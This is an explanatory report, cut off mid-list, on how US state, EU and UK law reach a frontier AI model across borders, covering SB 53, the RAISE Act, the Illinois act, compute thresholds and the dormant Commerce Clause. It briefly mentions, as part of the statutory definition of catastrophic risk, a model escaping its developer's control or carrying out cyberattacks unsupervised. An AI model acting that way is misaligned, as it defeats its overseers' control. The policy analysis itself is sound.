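# Who oversees an AI system that crosses US state, EU member state and UK national borders

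## How one AI model comes under several governments at once

An AI model is a trained program that produces text, code, images or decisions, and the most capable general models are called frontier models. US state laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Few companies can afford to build one, but people almost everywhere use them. Several layers of government have some power over each model, but none controls everything from its development to its effects. These layers are the federal government and the states in the United States, the European Union (EU) and its 27 member states, and the United Kingdom with its legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

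Earlier kinds of AI came under several governments less often. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a system built for one task is usually custom-made, with its data and machines in a single jurisdiction, whereas a developer can easily move a general-purpose model across a border. Training or offering the same model may be legal in one jurisdiction but not in another.

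### From training to harm

A hypothetical company in San Francisco trains a model in a data centre in Texas and runs it on servers in Virginia. The company sells access to a software firm in Germany, which builds the model into an assistant for summarising and drafting documents and sells the assistant at home and abroad. A hospital in Ohio uses the assistant for patients' notes, and the city council in Edinburgh uses it for letters to residents. Six stages in the model's life can each come under a different government.

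| Stage | What happens | Where, in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer runs data through the model until it performs well | Texas |
| Hosting | Servers run the finished model and answer requests | Virginia |
| Release, or deployment | The developer makes the model available to others | Decided in San Francisco, with effect wherever access is on sale |
| Integration | Another firm builds the model into its own product | Germany |
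| Use | An organisation or a person puts the product to work | Ohio and Edinburgh |
| Harm | Someone suffers a loss or an injury | Ohio, Edinburgh, or wherever the output ends up |

Real chains are often longer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes firms that get a model through a hosting company or an online model library instead of from its developer, so the German firm might well buy access from a cloud company in yet another country. Deployment generally means making a model available, but in EU law a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a German hospital using the assistant. The San Francisco company is a "provider", which in EU law means whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

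Lawmakers choose which of these stages bring a company under their law, and they tend to choose several. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Training in a Texas data centre probably counts as developing a system in Texas, but this gives the state little power over the company, because the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer and the act's main enforcer, cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

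The AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, applies mainly to AI placed on the Union market. According to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the text, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on that market, even if the provider has no office in Europe. The San Francisco company is therefore covered because it sold its model to the German firm. The Act also covers foreign organisations when the output of their AI system is used in the Union, so the Ohio hospital could be covered if it sent a machine-written summary to a clinic in Munich. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

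*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the Act's duties for model providers, system providers and deployers, and finds that several of these layers may apply to a composite system at once. Here the San Francisco company is responsible for the model, the German firm for the assistant, and the German firm's customers in the EU for how they use it.

Training data can also bring a developer under EU law. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* argues that a developer who trained a model on the personal data of EU residents likely violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and asks how regulators should treat a local firm that only adapts the finished model. "Likely" may be too strong, since the GDPR allows companies to process personal data on several grounds besides consent, but the question of how to treat the local firm remains.

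The most familiar basis for a state's authority over an AI system is that the system is used and causes harm there. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under Florida law, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) expressly disclaims any federal claim. The defendant companies are Delaware entities with their main offices in San Francisco. Florida relies on its long-arm statute to bring them before a court in Highlands County. This statute lets Florida courts hear cases against outsiders with sufficient ties to the state, and Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users there and earns millions of dollars a year from them. Under this theory, it does not matter where OpenAI trained the model or where its servers are.

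Of the six stages, hosting is subject to the least AI law, because little AI law in the three systems depends on where the servers are. Virginia still has ordinary power over a building on its soil, including its permits, and its courts can issue orders to the operator. Territorial limits matter most for a model that nobody sells through a central service. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a domestic regulator has direct authority only over the deployers, users and licensees inside its borders, which leaves out a foreign provider who never sells there. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and run a copy, so switching off one set of servers would not stop its use.

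### A federation, a union and a state with devolved parliaments

The United States is a federation whose written constitution divides power between the national government and the states and binds both. Hodder Education's *Sovereignty and devolution*, a teaching text, stresses that Congress is subordinate to the constitution, so courts can strike down federal laws that conflict with it. Congress may legislate only under powers that the constitution grants, of which the power over interstate commerce is among the broadest, and the states keep general power over the rest. A valid federal law preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it. Little federal law on AI exists to preempt state laws. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as executive and voluntary, with binding rules coming from the states and from sector-specific law, such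 as that on medical devices. Congress declined in July 2025 to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these laws as much lighter than the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

The EU is a union of sovereign states that have given it some of their powers by treaty. Under the principle of conferral, which appears in the *Common Provisions* of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act only within those powers, and its members keep all others. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) lists the internal market and consumer protection among the powers that the Union and its members share. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*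 leaves national security solely to each member state. The AI Act rests mainly on the internal-market power. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest.

Germany's legal position is very different from Ohio's because Germany is not a subnational government. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion 2/13* (2014) states that the EU "cannot be considered to be a State". But the same opinion adds that where members have transferred powers to the EU, EU law governs their relations with one another to the exclusion of any other law, and this now covers much of AI regulation. The first recital of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless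 the Act explicitly authorises it. Recitals explain a law but are not binding in themselves, and a later one leaves room for national labour law and the protection of minors. Even so, a German regulator facing an American model is in roughly the position an Ohio regulator would be in if Congress passed a national AI law, because a higher authority has set the main rules and the product can arrive through any neighbour's market. For now, Ohio arguably has more freedom than Germany to write AI rules, even though it is not sovereign.

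In the United Kingdom, the Parliament at Westminster is sovereign and has devolved some of its lawmaking to Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. The House of Commons Library calls this a "reserved powers" model. The Institute for Fiscal Studies explains that the Scottish and Welsh legislatures may make laws on whatever the UK Parliament has not reserved to itself, though this division does not always match how policy works in practice. Westminster can still legislate on devolved subjects, which is the sharpest contrast with a federation. The *Scotland Act 1998* preserves that power and adds only that Parliament "will not normally" use it without the Scottish Parliament's consent. The UK Supreme Court held in 2017 that courts cannot enforce this promise. In the Edinburgh example, local government is devolved and data protection is reserved, so one faulty letter from the council can concern both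 governments.

### Four tests for an oversight gap

An oversight gap exists when no single authority has everything it needs to act on a problem. An authority needs jurisdiction over the company or the conduct, and information about what the model does and what went wrong. It also needs enough staff, money and technical skill, and the power to make the developer change, delay or withdraw the model in time to stop the problem. There is no gap if one authority lacks some of these but another has them all.

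A regulator can know about a danger and still lack jurisdiction over it. Suppose the San Francisco company trains a successor model in Texas, keeps it in the laboratory and has no plans to sell it in Europe. Officials in Brussels learn from a leaked memo that the model can plan attacks on power grids. They have the facts and can call on experts, but they have no jurisdiction under the AI Act because it excludes development before a model comes to market.

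Suppose an update to the model in Virginia causes the assistant to invent debts, and the Edinburgh council sends letters demanding money from people who owe nothing. A British regulator can question the council, but the council knows only the German firm that sold it the assistant, and that firm never heard about the update. This failure of information is the most realistic of the four. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that users understand best how they will use a system but may not know of flaws that others found earlier in the supply chain, and that no single actor has a complete picture. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a firm can see beyond its own contract partners. A regulator who starts from the harm has to work back through those contracts, in this case across two borders.

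A lack of capacity is less visible. A German market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on the market against EU rules, might receive a full file on the assistant and have the power to investigate and impose a fine, but employ nobody who can test a language model, so the file would go unexamined. Some evidence suggests that member states have been slow to set up enforcement. They had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reports that the Commission's list in March 2026 held eight contact points out of 27. The list counts offices rather than engineers, so it is only a rough sign of staffing.

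To see how the power to stop a system works, suppose the assistant is also sold in Texas, and the state's attorney general has proof that its makers designed it to encourage crime, which the Texas act forbids. The act requires the attorney general to give written notice and wait 60 days before suing, during which the assistant can stay in use. If the company fixes the violation and documents the fix in that time, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise, a court can impose $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation it finds incurable, and the attorney general can seek an injunction, a court order against further violations. Support for stronger powers has declined. CSIS notes that the vetoed California bill contained a shutdown duty and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York does.

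A government can cut off access to an AI model quickly when it already has a suitable law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two models from Anthropic. A similar order against the imaginary company could cut off the German firm and the Edinburgh council, and perhaps also the hospital in Ohio, because it gets an American model through a German product.

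### When several authorities act at once

Oversight can also overlap, with several authorities acting on the same conduct and making demands that may conflict. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reported the state attorney general's accusation that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings. Less than two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company and had requested information on a wide range of topics. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Parallel inquiries like these need not conflict, but they can lead to different orders about the same product. The company must then build separate versions or apply the strictest terms everywhere.

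In a sharper conflict, the German firm could not obey both governments. An Ohio court might order it to preserve all its logs as evidence in a patient's lawsuit, while a German data protection authority orders it to delete the personal data in them.

Overlaps and gaps can also occur together. Regulators in Ohio, Germany and Britain might each demand documents about the same bad update, at real cost to the companies, yet none of them might be able to get the model in Virginia switched off. Resolving an overlap requires a rule on whose decision prevails, while filling a gap means giving somebody a power or a source of information that nobody yet has. A federal law that overrode the state rules would remove much of the overlap inside the United States, but it could open a gap if it put nothing in their place.

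## What brings a developer under California, New York or Illinois law

For frontier models, such a federal law would mainly displace three state statutes. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives 1 January 2026 as the start date of California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act both start on 1 January 2027, so California's is the only one in force for a few more weeks. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes its act as modelled substantially on the other two. Long passages of the three texts match word for word.

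All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The Edinburgh letters demanding money that nobody owes and a wrong dose in a patient's summary in Ohio would both fall far short of this definition.

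### The words that connect a developer to a state

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has no territorial words in its definitions or main duties. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", wherever that happened. Read literally, this would oblige a laboratory in Toronto with no Californian customers to publish reports under California law. A court would be unlikely to go that far, because California courts presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature made that intention clear. They also need jurisdiction over the defendant. The required connection to California therefore comes from general law. Anybody with a claim can sue a company in its home state, so headquarters is the firmest basis, while an outside company that sells in California can expect a suit there connected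 with those sales. SB 53 comes closest to a territorial test in its whistleblower part, which lets an employee seek an injunction in a county where the employer "resides or transacts business", but this only determines which county's court hears the case.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly limits its duties to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A head office in Manhattan is therefore not enough if the model is developed, deployed and operated elsewhere. Training the model in the state is enough, and because "in part" sets no minimum, a few researchers fine-tuning it in a Brooklyn office might be enough too. Deploying means giving outsiders access to the model, which covers a developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers. The act does not define "operating". Running the model on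 servers in Buffalo would surely count, but it is less clear whether a model hosted in Virginia operates partly in New York when somebody in Albany types a question into it. This will rarely matter, since a developer with users in Albany has usually deployed the model there as well.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such clause, and suggests that New York's clause could help the state in a dispute over state burdens on interstate commerce. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research.

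The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts its territorial limit in the registration section. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement, keep it current and pay a fee if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". New York has almost the same rule in addition to its general territorial limit. The Illinois sections on safety frameworks, transparency reports and incidents have no territorial limit, so on those points Illinois is closer to California. A developer with no business in Illinois could argue that the registration section shows which developers the legislature meant to cover. The state could respond with an argument familiar in American courts, that the legislature knew how to write a territorial limit and chose not to repeat it.

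The wording of these laws matters little in practice for the largest companies. A developer that sells a chatbot subscription in all fifty states deploys its model in New York and Illinois and has customers in California. The wording matters more for a developer that is foreign, sells only to other businesses, or does not release its best model.

### Thresholds, duties and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
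|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial words | None in the main duties | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | In the registration rule |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
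| Independent audit | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years, or after a material change | Every year, or after a material change |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
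| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties a year later |

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report need only give a web address, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

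Large developers must also summarise in their transparency reports their assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage such risks. It covers ten topics, from the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous to the security of unreleased model weights. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards and faces a penalty if it breaks its own framework, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking. New York may leave slightly less room for this, because its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

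These duties begin before release. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If the San Francisco company keeps its successor model in the laboratory, outside EU jurisdiction, but assesses the risk of using it internally, California's Office of Emergency Services should still receive a summary of the findings. The summary is confidential. California lets the company choose a different schedule, whereas New York's office has to agree to one.

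Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls these "third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", which slightly overstates their scope. Under the enacted text, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section on frameworks and transparency and assesses the developer's internal controls, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass. The independence rules are fairly strict. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor also gets unredacted versions of the documents the company published. The company may remove trade secrets and security details from the copy of the audit report that goes to the public and state officials.

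A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without registering there. The filing is about the company and lists its names, offices, main owners and contact people. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier stage of the bill, set a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. Both states also divide the cost of running the law among developers.

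In California and New York, the main penalties apply only to large developers. If a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, it would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it could not be fined under these provisions for failing to do either. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, though fines for repeated violations could add up.

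None of the main penalty provisions gives an official the power to stop a model. An attorney general might be able to get an injunction under general law on unfair business practices, but the violation would probably be a missing document or a broken promise, and a court could remedy a missing document by ordering the developer to publish it. California is considering stronger powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that an executive order of September 2026 gave a working group two months to propose improvements to the state's AI safety laws. Anthropic responded in October that the attorney general should be able to ask a court to pause the release, internal use or further development of a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors inside the companies, but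 did not back court orders to block risky models.

### The example company in six states

Suppose the San Francisco company used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its model and had revenue of $2 billion last year. It would then be a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, and its head office there clearly puts it within the state's jurisdiction. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, and does not require the third party to be in California. The sale to the German firm is therefore a deployment, and the company must publish a transparency report before or at the time of the sale.

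New York has no role in the example, because nobody there builds, hosts or uses the model. If the German firm sold its assistant to a clinic in Buffalo, the model would arguably be deployed or operating partly in New York, and the act's general limit does not depend on who arranged this. The registration rule is harder to apply. It covers a large developer that itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state, but the San Francisco company made its model available only to a firm in Germany and runs it on servers in Virginia. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the company to register, since a filing costs little compared with a dispute. A clinic in Chicago would raise the same problem under the Illinois registration rule. Even without that clinic, the company could not be sure that the other Illinois duties did not apply to it.

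The others in the chain (the German firm, the Ohio hospital, the Edinburgh council and whoever owns the servers) have no duties under these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. California and Illinois also define a developer by whether it trains the model.

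Texas, Virginia and Ohio had no law of this kind when Illinois became the third state to enact one. Texas's general AI act probably covers the company, but it does not require a developer to assess whether its model could help somebody attack a power grid. In Virginia the company is a customer, or perhaps the owner, of a data centre. Ohio licenses the hospital and its doctors, and its courts hear malpractice claims, so the state can influence whether and how doctors use the assistant. To act against the developer over the model itself, an Ohio official would need an argument like the one Florida makes in its suit against OpenAI, that a company with enough business in a state must answer there for harm done there. That argument is harder to make with a German firm in between, because the San Francisco company has no direct customer in Ohio.

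Ohio residents get one benefit from the Californian law. It requires the company to post its framework and transparency report on a public website, where a hospital in Ohio can read them before it buys.

### What a hosting state controls

A state has power over the data centres within its borders as buildings. Counties and cities decide through zoning where a data centre may stand and how much noise it may make. State utility regulators approve the terms on which it gets electricity and decide who pays for new power lines, which can determine whether a project goes ahead. Environmental agencies issue permits for the diesel generators that keep servers running in a blackout. Virginia exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on their equipment in return for investment and jobs, and the legislature could withdraw or change the exemption.

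Most of these powers matter more before construction than after it. Powers over electricity are a partial exception. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires very large new electricity users, including data centres, to cut their demand during grid emergencies. If a heatwave caused such an emergency, the company could have to interrupt its training run in Texas. But the grid operator would have no reason to intervene because of evidence that the model was learning to design weapons.

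These powers don't extend to what a model does. A permit for a generator limits its emissions and running hours, and the official who issues it has no legal reason to ask which model the electricity feeds or how that model answers questions about pathogens. The operator of the building may not know either, if it rents capacity to a cloud company that rents it to others. If Virginia closed the building for a fire hazard, the San Francisco company could send its customers' requests to servers in another state, provided it had spare capacity. Virginia could therefore do little more than make the current model slower or more expensive for a while. Training is harder to move, because a large run needs a great many chips working closely together, so Texas could probably delay the company's next model by holding up power or a permit.

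A state legislature could claim more authority over developers whose servers are in the state. If the company had placed its servers in Chicago instead of Virginia, it would be operating a frontier model in Illinois and would have to register there from January. Virginia could adopt the same rule, but it has reason to hesitate, since a developer that dislikes the rule can take its investment to another state.

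Local governments have less power than states to regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how these developers manage catastrophic risk, and the engrossed Illinois bill gave the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models. A Californian county can still refuse planning permission for a data centre because it would be too noisy.

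### Models that fall below 10^26

All three laws use the same training-compute threshold, 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, made the same point that day. He added that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that compute was a poorer guide to capability than outsiders had assumed, according to a Chinese technology news report (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). He cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as one that the compute threshold had kept outside regulation.

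The laws count the computing used for the first training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on a base model and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25, and the model is outside all three laws. If the company later uses another 2 × 10^25 on an update, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26, and the updated version is a frontier model. This rule does not bring Anthropic's figures over the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the company's clarification that its figures already include reinforcement learning.

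Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation that can give the small model much of the large one's ability. The computing used to train the large model probably does not count toward the small model's total, because the developer trained a new model and did not modify the old one. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one 2 × 10^25, the small one therefore appears to fall below the threshold. MultiState notes that the original New York bill covered distilled models and that the final version leaves them out.

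If another company fine-tunes a frontier model, the result could be a frontier model last changed by a company that is not a frontier developer. Suppose the German firm adapts the San Francisco company's model with 10^23 operations of its own. The adapted model may well still be a frontier model, since the original training counts towards its total. But California and New York define a frontier developer as somebody who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the German firm has used about a three-thousandth of what the original training took. Illinois defines the term slightly differently, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, but the result is probably the same.

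How the three laws apply to a model below the line depends first on its developer. A company that has never trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 is not a frontier developer, and none of the laws applies to it, however capable its models are. A company that has trained or begun to train even one is a frontier developer for all purposes, but many of its duties apply only to the models above the line. Anthropic referred only to "most" of its 2026 models, and a commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the largest, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. If that guess is right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, and its legal position on a smaller Claude model is as follows.

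| Duty | What it attaches to | Effect on a model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The large developer, for its frontier models | The framework must exist but need not cover this model |
| Transparency report | Deployment of a frontier model | Lapses |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Frontier models | Lapses |
| Incident reports | Frontier models | Lapses; California and Illinois encourage a voluntary report |
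| Truthful statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier models, through the definition of the risk | Largely lapses |
| Truthful statements about the framework | The large developer | Remains |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | A frontier model in the state | Lapses, unless the developer also has a larger model there |
| Yearly audit in Illinois, from 2028 | The large developer | Remains, but the auditor checks only duties that apply |
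| Whistleblower protection in California | Any general-purpose model of a frontier developer | Remains |

The company's own framework might partly fill the gap. If Anthropic promises in it to test every model it releases, failing to test a smaller one looks like a breach, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty. Anthropic would have a decent defence that any promise about smaller models was voluntary, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk and defines that risk by reference to frontier models.

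California's whistleblower rules are the only part of the law that defines catastrophic risk by reference to "foundation" models, meaning general models trained on broad data, with no minimum amount of computing. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer can therefore warn the attorney general about a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and the company may not retaliate. The company has no duty to report the same danger, so the attorney general would learn of it only if an employee chose to report it.

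Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, and an outsider cannot work out the figure from a finished model. If a developer publishes no transparency report, California or New York officials cannot easily tell whether the developer broke the law or stayed below the compute threshold.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The change would immediately cover many more models, and Anthropic deserves some credit for arguing for heavier duties on itself. But a lower threshold would have the same weakness if algorithms keep improving. McCandlish also argued that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

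California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can estimate its training compute in advance, but outsiders can't easily verify the figure. Outsiders can repeat tests of capability, but nobody has the results until the model exists. The legislature would have to pass any change. It could also keep the compute threshold and extend the law's other duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases, which the whistleblower provisions already cover. That would include Anthropic's smaller models, but not those of a capable rival that has never trained a model above the threshold.

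## How far the US Constitution lets a state regulate AI built elsewhere

A developer that objects to a state's frontier AI law can ask Congress to displace it or ask a federal court to strike it down. In court, its main argument about state borders would rest on the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that the Supreme Court has long inferred from the Constitution's grant to Congress of power over commerce "among the several States". The limit is meant to keep the country a single market, and it can invalidate a state law even if Congress has passed nothing on the subject.

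### Discrimination, excessive burdens and laws that cross borders

The most settled part of the doctrine bars a state from discriminating against businesses from other states. For example, New Jersey could not close its landfills to other states' rubbish, and Hawaii could not give a tax break to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. Both examples come from *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, a panel discussion among appellate lawyers hosted by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

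The three frontier laws look fairly safe on this point, because their computing and revenue thresholds are the same wherever a developer is based. New York's act is open to attack on one detail, its exemption for academic research at accredited colleges in the state, because a university in Massachusetts could object that it gets no such exemption. The Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption in 1997 because it favoured charities that served mainly Maine residents. A challenge to New York's exemption would matter little in practice, since hardly any university can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

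A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the Pike balancing test. In the 1970 case that gave the test its name, Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have forced the grower to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court struck down the order and said that an even-handed law stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Challengers rarely win, and several of their successes involved transport. Illinois required a kind of mudguard that other states did not, and changing mudguards at the border took two to four hours and could be dangerous. Iowa banned 65-foot trailers that were standard elsewhere in the Midwest, and the Court did not believe the state's claim that they were less safe.

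Many lawyers thought the Constitution separately limited extraterritorial laws, which control what people do in other states. In three cases between 1935 and 1989, the Court struck down state price rules for milk, spirits and beer, and its opinions criticised laws with the "practical effect" of controlling commerce elsewhere. Read literally, that language would threaten almost any state rule on AI development, because developers sell the same models nationwide.

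### What the pork case changed

The Supreme Court rejected the literal reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Californian voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from the offspring of those pigs. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would initially fall on producers in other states. The industry estimated that farmers would have to spend $290 million to $348 million on new housing and that production costs would rise by 9.2%. It conceded that the law imposed the same burdens on Californian farmers as on everyone else.

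All nine justices rejected a rule that would automatically invalidate any state law that changes what businesses do elsewhere. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the Court that many state laws have this effect, including income taxes, environmental rules and libel law. He read the milk, spirits and beer cases as concerning protectionism.

Some of the old limit survives. A state may not tie its prices to prices in other states, and at least one court has gone further. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down Minnesota's attempt to control the prices drug makers charged wholesalers, because the sales took place outside Minnesota. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for the American Innovators Network, an industry group, describes the decision. None of the three frontier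 laws sets prices.

A footnote in the pork case matters more for AI. It discusses *Edgar v. MITE*, a 1982 case about an Illinois law that let a state official scrutinise corporate takeover bids, including share sales wholly outside Illinois between people with no connection to it. A plurality of the justices (the largest group on the winning side, but short of a majority) found that the law reached too far. In the footnote, the Court distinguished Proposition 12, which covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California. The Court also noted a view that the Illinois law raised a question about "the territorial limits of state authority" under the Constitution's structure as much as one about commerce, but it did not say where those limits lie.

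Paul Mezzina, a lawyer on the a16z panel, uses pig farming to illustrate what may remain of the limit. California can ban the sale of pork from confined pigs. A California law against confining pigs in Iowa if their meat later reached California would be harder to defend, because it would regulate the farming directly. A challenger could also invoke the Due Process Clause, which stops a state from punishing people for conduct with which it has no valid connection. Another panellist, William Jay, gives the example of Idaho fining someone who flies from Virginia to England and drinks a pint there.

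The justices were much more divided on Pike. To avoid dismissal, the producers had to persuade a majority both that judges can weigh farmers' costs against the moral and health benefits Californians wanted, and that the complaint described a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the complaint show a substantial burden? | Vote on the Pike claim |
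|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let it continue |

The producers lost by five votes to four because only four justices thought both that a court could weigh the law's burden against its benefits and that the burden was substantial. Six justices held the first view and five held the second.

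The Pike test therefore survives, but lower courts have little guidance on how heavy a burden must be. Four justices found no substantial burden because producers could change all their farms, keep separate production lines for California, or stop selling there. They thought the doctrine does not protect a company's favoured "methods of operation". Arnold & Porter mistakenly presents this passage as the opinion of the Court, but five justices disagreed with it. It may still bind lower courts under a rule for finding the controlling opinion in a divided decision. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented from it, thought it did. Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023), written two weeks after the decision, called the test's status unclear.

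Critics of far-reaching state laws generally see the case as a setback. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out-of-State Economic Impacts* (2025) says it weakened an important check on the states and asks Congress and the executive to step in. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate constitutional doctrine, which it considers more important now that the Court has narrowed the existing one.

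### The argument from a single national model

Others argue that the pork case does not carry over to AI. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from a model trained to meet another's. The argument that Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, sets out has four steps:

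1. A developer trains one model for the whole country, because a run can last months and costs too much to repeat for fifty states.
2. A state rule on how to develop models changes that model or delays it.
3. People in other states then get the changed model, or get it late or never, although they had no vote on the rule.
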